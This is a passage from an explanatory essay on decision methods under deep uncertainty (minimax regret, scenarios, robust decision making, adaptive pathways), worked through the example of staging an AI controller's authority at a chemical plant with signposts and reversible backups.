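The figure falls only from 0.74 with ten experts to 0.71 with a hundred. Adding an operator who has run the reactor for twenty years and a chemist who has never met the supplier would probably improve the panel more than adding another ninety AI researchers.

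A whole panel can also be badly wrong about AI. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI on average a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

A panel is more useful for decisions when the owner asks it conditional questions, such as how likely a serious upset is if the controller gets full authority, and how likely if it only advises. The answers can mislead, because experts may infer from the condition what kind of plant it is. They might expect upsets in 3 percent of plants with full AI control and 5 percent of plants without it, only because well-run plants are the ones that adopt it. Giving the controller full authority would not make a badly run plant well run. The question should therefore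 describe one particular plant, with its present staff and equipment, and change only the controller's authority.

### Choosing by regret

When the panel's answers range from 2 to 60 percent and nobody will revise theirs, the owner can use minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 and that doesn't require probabilities. For each possible future, the owner finds the best available payoff and subtracts the payoff of each choice from it. The difference is the regret, which is how much better the owner could have done by knowing that future in advance. The owner then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

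| Choice | AI is reliable | Rare serious faults | Progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI control | 0 | 110 | 30 | 110 |
| Staged authority | 40 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Waiting | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Staging is the best option by a wide margin. Waiting does almost as badly as full control, because under this rule a missed gain of 100 weighs as much as a loss of 100. Owners who would rather miss a gain than risk a fatal explosion may reject that assumption.

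A more cautious rule, max-min, compares only the worst payoffs, which here are −80, 5 and 0, so it also favours staging. But if staging lost 5 million in a stall instead of earning 5, max-min would favour waiting, which gives up 60 million in the best future to avoid losing 5 million in the worst. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, calls max-min decisions "often too conservative" for this kind of reason. Staging's largest regret would still be 40 after the same change.

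Adding an option that the regret rule would never select can change which option it recommends. Suppose someone suggests installing the controller in three other plants at once, for payoffs of 300, −400 and −100. The largest regret of this gamble is 430, so the rule would not select it. But the gamble raises the best payoff in the first future to 300, which raises the largest regret to 200 for full control, 240 for staging and 300 for waiting. The rule now recommends full control instead. An owner who uses the rule should therefore list only options that are seriously on offer, and be suspicious of a supplier who adds a spectacular one.

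### Scenarios

Both rules depend on a list of possible futures, and scenario planning is the traditional way to draw one up. A planning team agrees on the decision it has to make and lists the forces that could affect that decision. It then picks the forces that are both important and uncertain, and writes a consistent story for each combination of their possible outcomes. The team tests every plan against every story and notes which early signs would distinguish one story from another.

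Scenarios for the plant might combine two forces, how reliable AI control turns out to be and how strictly the regulator treats it. The least obvious of the four combinations is reliable AI under strict rules. The owner might then have to switch off a controller that works well, and would need operators who can still run the reactor. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announces a report that uses scenarios on a much larger scale, with eight for how artificial general intelligence could change the balance between countries.

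Detail makes a story about the future easier to imagine, and so makes it seem likelier. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group rated a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break as more likely than another group rated a break for any reason. Those ratings can't both be right, because a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion. A team also can't cover most possible futures with stories, since ten uncertain forces with three levels each give 59,049 combinations and a board will read only about four stories.

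### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in 2003, the analyst starts with a plan and uses a computer to search for futures in which the plan would fail. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method's purpose as better decisions under deep uncertainty rather than better predictions.

The first step is to list what is uncertain, what the owner could do, how actions lead to results, and what counts as success. Suppose the plan is full AI control and three things are uncertain. The controller might save 2, 4, 6 or 8 million dollars a year. It might cause a serious fault once every 50, 20, 10 or 5 years. Each fault might cost 10, 20, 50 or 100 million dollars. Combining these values gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 futures, though real studies often use thousands. The plan fails if faults cost more in an average year than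 the controller saves.

Next, the analyst tests the plan in all 64 futures. For example, if a fault occurs every ten years and costs 50 million, the average loss is 5 million a year, so the plan fails if it saves 2 or 4 million a year and succeeds if it saves 6 or 8 million. The plan fails in 18 of the futures. The analyst chose the levels, and nobody has said how likely each one is, so this result can't be read as a 28 percent chance of failure.

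The third step, called scenario discovery, is to look for what the failures have in common. A widely used program starts with the full range of futures and removes thin slices, keeping the part where failures are most concentrated. Coverage measures the share of all failures that fall within that part, and density measures the share of futures within it in which the plan fails.

| Description of the dangerous futures | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
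|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 64 | 18 | 100% | 28% |
| A fault at least every 10 years, costing at least 50 million | 16 | 14 | 78% | 88% |
| A fault at least every 10 years, costing 100 million | 8 | 8 | 44% | 100% |

The middle description is the most useful. It leaves out the yearly saving, so the owner can stop arguing about the price of steam and find out whether a fault could cost 50 million.

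The owner then changes the plan to address the weakness and tests it again. Suppose a simple reserve controller would limit the cost of any fault to 20 million but would reduce the yearly saving by 1 million. The new plan fails in 10 futures instead of 18, and the worst average loss falls from 18 million a year to 3 million. But in three futures where the original plan broke even, the new one loses money. All ten remaining failures combine a fault at least every ten years with an original saving of 4 million or less, so the price of steam matters after all. The owner can keep revising the plan until the remaining failures seem acceptable or too far-fetched to spend money preventing.

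Lempert and colleagues applied the method to sustainable development over the twenty-first century. Fixed policies did badly in many of their simulated futures, while a policy that set an environmental target but relaxed it if meeting it became too expensive did better. Mangin, Bluck and colleagues (2025) used robust decision making to evaluate British state support for nuclear power. For AI, the method has so far been advocated more than used. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sensibly proposes generating thousands of scenarios with existing software and designing AI policies that work in nearly all of them.

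The main weakness is the model that connects actions to results. If the reactor model leaves out unreacted feed, the search will not find that danger, however many futures it tries. A partial remedy is to use models that disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, varying the structure of the economic models as well as the numbers in them. The plant's owner could similarly run the search in two simulators written by different teams and treat any disagreement between them as a reason for a physical test.

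### Adaptive pathways and signposts

The revised policy in the RAND study worked because it could change later. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues built a method around this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals. They then map which actions could follow which, choose a first action that keeps good options open, and decide in advance which signposts will trigger a switch.

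One example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, which Britain's Environment Agency adopted in 2012. The plan ties its measures to the observed sea level and other indicators, and uses fixed dates only as a guide. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The first estimate was 15 years too late, but this did Londoners little harm because the agency noticed decades before water could have come over the walls.

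A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a plant needs at least six operators who can run the reactor by hand, loses two a year, and takes 18 months to train replacements. The owner has to start training when nine are left, because 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9. An owner who waits until there are six will be down to three by the time the replacements are ready.

The staged plan for the controller could use signposts like these:

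| Signpost | Widen the controller's authority if | Go back a stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between human interventions | 6,000 hours pass without one, including periods with old catalyst and new feed | Operators intervene twice in a month |
| Faults caught by independent safeguards | Safeguards block nothing, and planned tests show that they still work | A safeguard catches a danger that the controller missed |
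| Time to return to manual control | Every shift manages it within 10 minutes in a drill | Any shift takes more than 30 minutes |

The 6,000 hours come from the rule for clean records. If there are no interventions in that time, the owner can be 95 percent confident that interventions happen less than once every 2,000 hours, as long as conditions stay the same. Reaching 6,000 hours takes just over eight months. The other numbers are judgements, and each plant would need to set its own.

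People may start working towards a number once something depends on it. Operators who know that an intervention will delay the project may let the controller carry on when they should step in, and the first signpost would then improve while the plant became more dangerous. The second is harder to manipulate, since a relay operates regardless of the project's schedule. The October practices recommend replaying an incident before an agent resumes work, to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The owner could do the same after a safeguard catches something.

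The most useful signpost for the growth of automated industry is probably the number of robots that customers outside the robot maker's own group pay for by the hour or the task, and that work with no engineer standing by. Shipment figures don't show how many robots meet these conditions. A regulator might decide now that when such robots work 5 percent of maintenance hours in its region, it will double its inspection staff within two years, and that when they reach 20 percent, it will review every safety rule that assumes a human is present.

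The Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows how to set thresholds in advance. For each of its 12 measures of explosive growth, it simulates what the data would have looked like without a takeoff. A measure at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. The lab left out the ratio of capital to output, which the economist William Nordhaus had suggested, because a takeoff might raise the ratio at first and lower it later.

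Thresholds also produce false alarms. If nothing had changed, each measure would have a 20 percent chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so on average two or three of the 12 would reach it. Five have reached it. If the measures were independent, five or more would do so by luck about 7 percent of the time, but the real chance is higher because several of them move together. A planner can reduce false alarms by requiring more measures to reach the threshold or to stay there longer, but will then detect a real takeoff later. The lab's measures already lag because it deliberately tracks economic effects rather than the more speculative signs that might come before them.

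### What it costs to be able to turn back

An organisation can switch to another path only if that path still exists. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Until testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in the newsletter of TinyFish, an AI company). Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the agencies also recommend introducing agents step by step and reassessing them continuously, which is close to the staged option in the table.

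Reversibility costs money, and the owner can work out how much it is worth paying. Keeping the spare boiler in working order might cost 2 million dollars a year, or 10 million over five years. If a flaw forced the plant back to its old way of running, the boiler would reduce the loss from 60 million to 5 million. Keeping it therefore pays on average if the chance of such a flaw within five years is more than 10/55, or about 18 percent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has extra value when the decision-maker expects to learn something before choosing again. The boiler is only insurance if no one is going to test the controller further, but if a long trial is under way at a similar plant, it may be worth keeping even at a somewhat higher price until the results arrive.

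Backups decay, though. A boiler that nobody has lit for four years may not start, and an old controller may no longer match the valves, so the owner should count a backup as available only if somebody has used it recently. Being able to reverse a decision also doesn't protect people standing next to a reactor when it explodes, so the plant still needs safety layers. Finally, some gains require a commitment that is hard to reverse. A plant redesigned around simple robot grippers can't easily go back to human fitters, and an owner who insists on keeping that option will never get the full benefit of the robots.

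### Objections and the evidence

Critics of these methods point out that the analyst chooses which futures to include and can therefore choose the answer. For example, the plant could add to its table a fourth future in which a flawed software update also disables the old controller, with payoffs of −150 for full control, −110 for staging and 0 for waiting. The largest regrets would then be 150, 110 and 100, respectively, and the rule would now recommend waiting. A manager who wanted to block the project could always find such a future. Expected value is less exposed to this because an absurd future gets a tiny probability, whereas in a regret table it counts as much as any other.

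Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and having experts, decision makers and the public work out solutions together. At the plant, the operators and the neighbouring units would propose futures as well as the manager, which makes a rigged list less likely. Requiring a mechanism for each future also helps. For example, the flawed update belongs in the table if both controllers get their software from the same server. The owner can remove that risk by giving the controllers separate software sources, and this may be the most valuable result of the exercise.

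These methods leave out any future that nobody imagines, however many people take part. None of the methods fully solves this problem, and their defenders mostly claim only that a spare boiler or a limited feed pump helps whatever causes a failure. An owner who picks a plan partly for that reason is relying on judgement that is not in any table.

Caution can also forfeit gains. If the first set of probabilities is right, staging costs the owner 18.5 million on average compared with full control. Other people may lose too, since a controller that makes fewer mistakes than tired operators would have prevented accidents during the years the owner spends testing it. Binder's argument about competition also applies here, because a firm or country that always chose the careful option could fall far behind one that did not. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026, RAND) counters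 that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. That is plausible where accidents would set an industry back by years, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power, but less plausible where the competition is short.

The robust choice is sometimes to act sooner. The climate study with several models found that allowing for their disagreement favoured cutting emissions faster. In the plant's regret table, the largest regret from waiting is more than twice the largest regret from staging. People who cite deep uncertainty as a reason to do nothing usually leave out the harm that doing nothing can cause.

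The hardest objection to answer is that few people have checked whether organisations that use these methods end up better off. The best evidence covers the narrower tools, such as Delphi groups, which have been tested in experiments, and reference classes, which have been tested on past projects. In a 2017 experiment on robust decision making, Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a way to manage a fishery, and gave some a tool that presented scenarios and others one that presented forecasts. The scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of futures, apparently because it paid more attention to the worst cases. Although the tool changed what people chose, the experiment doesn't show that their choices would have led to larger catches. One of the researchers had also helped to invent robust decision making.

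Results from real decisions would be more convincing but are difficult to interpret. A plan that protects against ten possible futures will look wasteful in nine of them, and only one will happen at any given plant. Comparing hundreds of plants could solve this problem if some extended AI control in stages with preset triggers and others did not, and if both groups reported their near misses, hours of operation and savings in the same format. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations could share them. If that work covered industrial plants from the start, their regulators could have the first such comparison within a few years.
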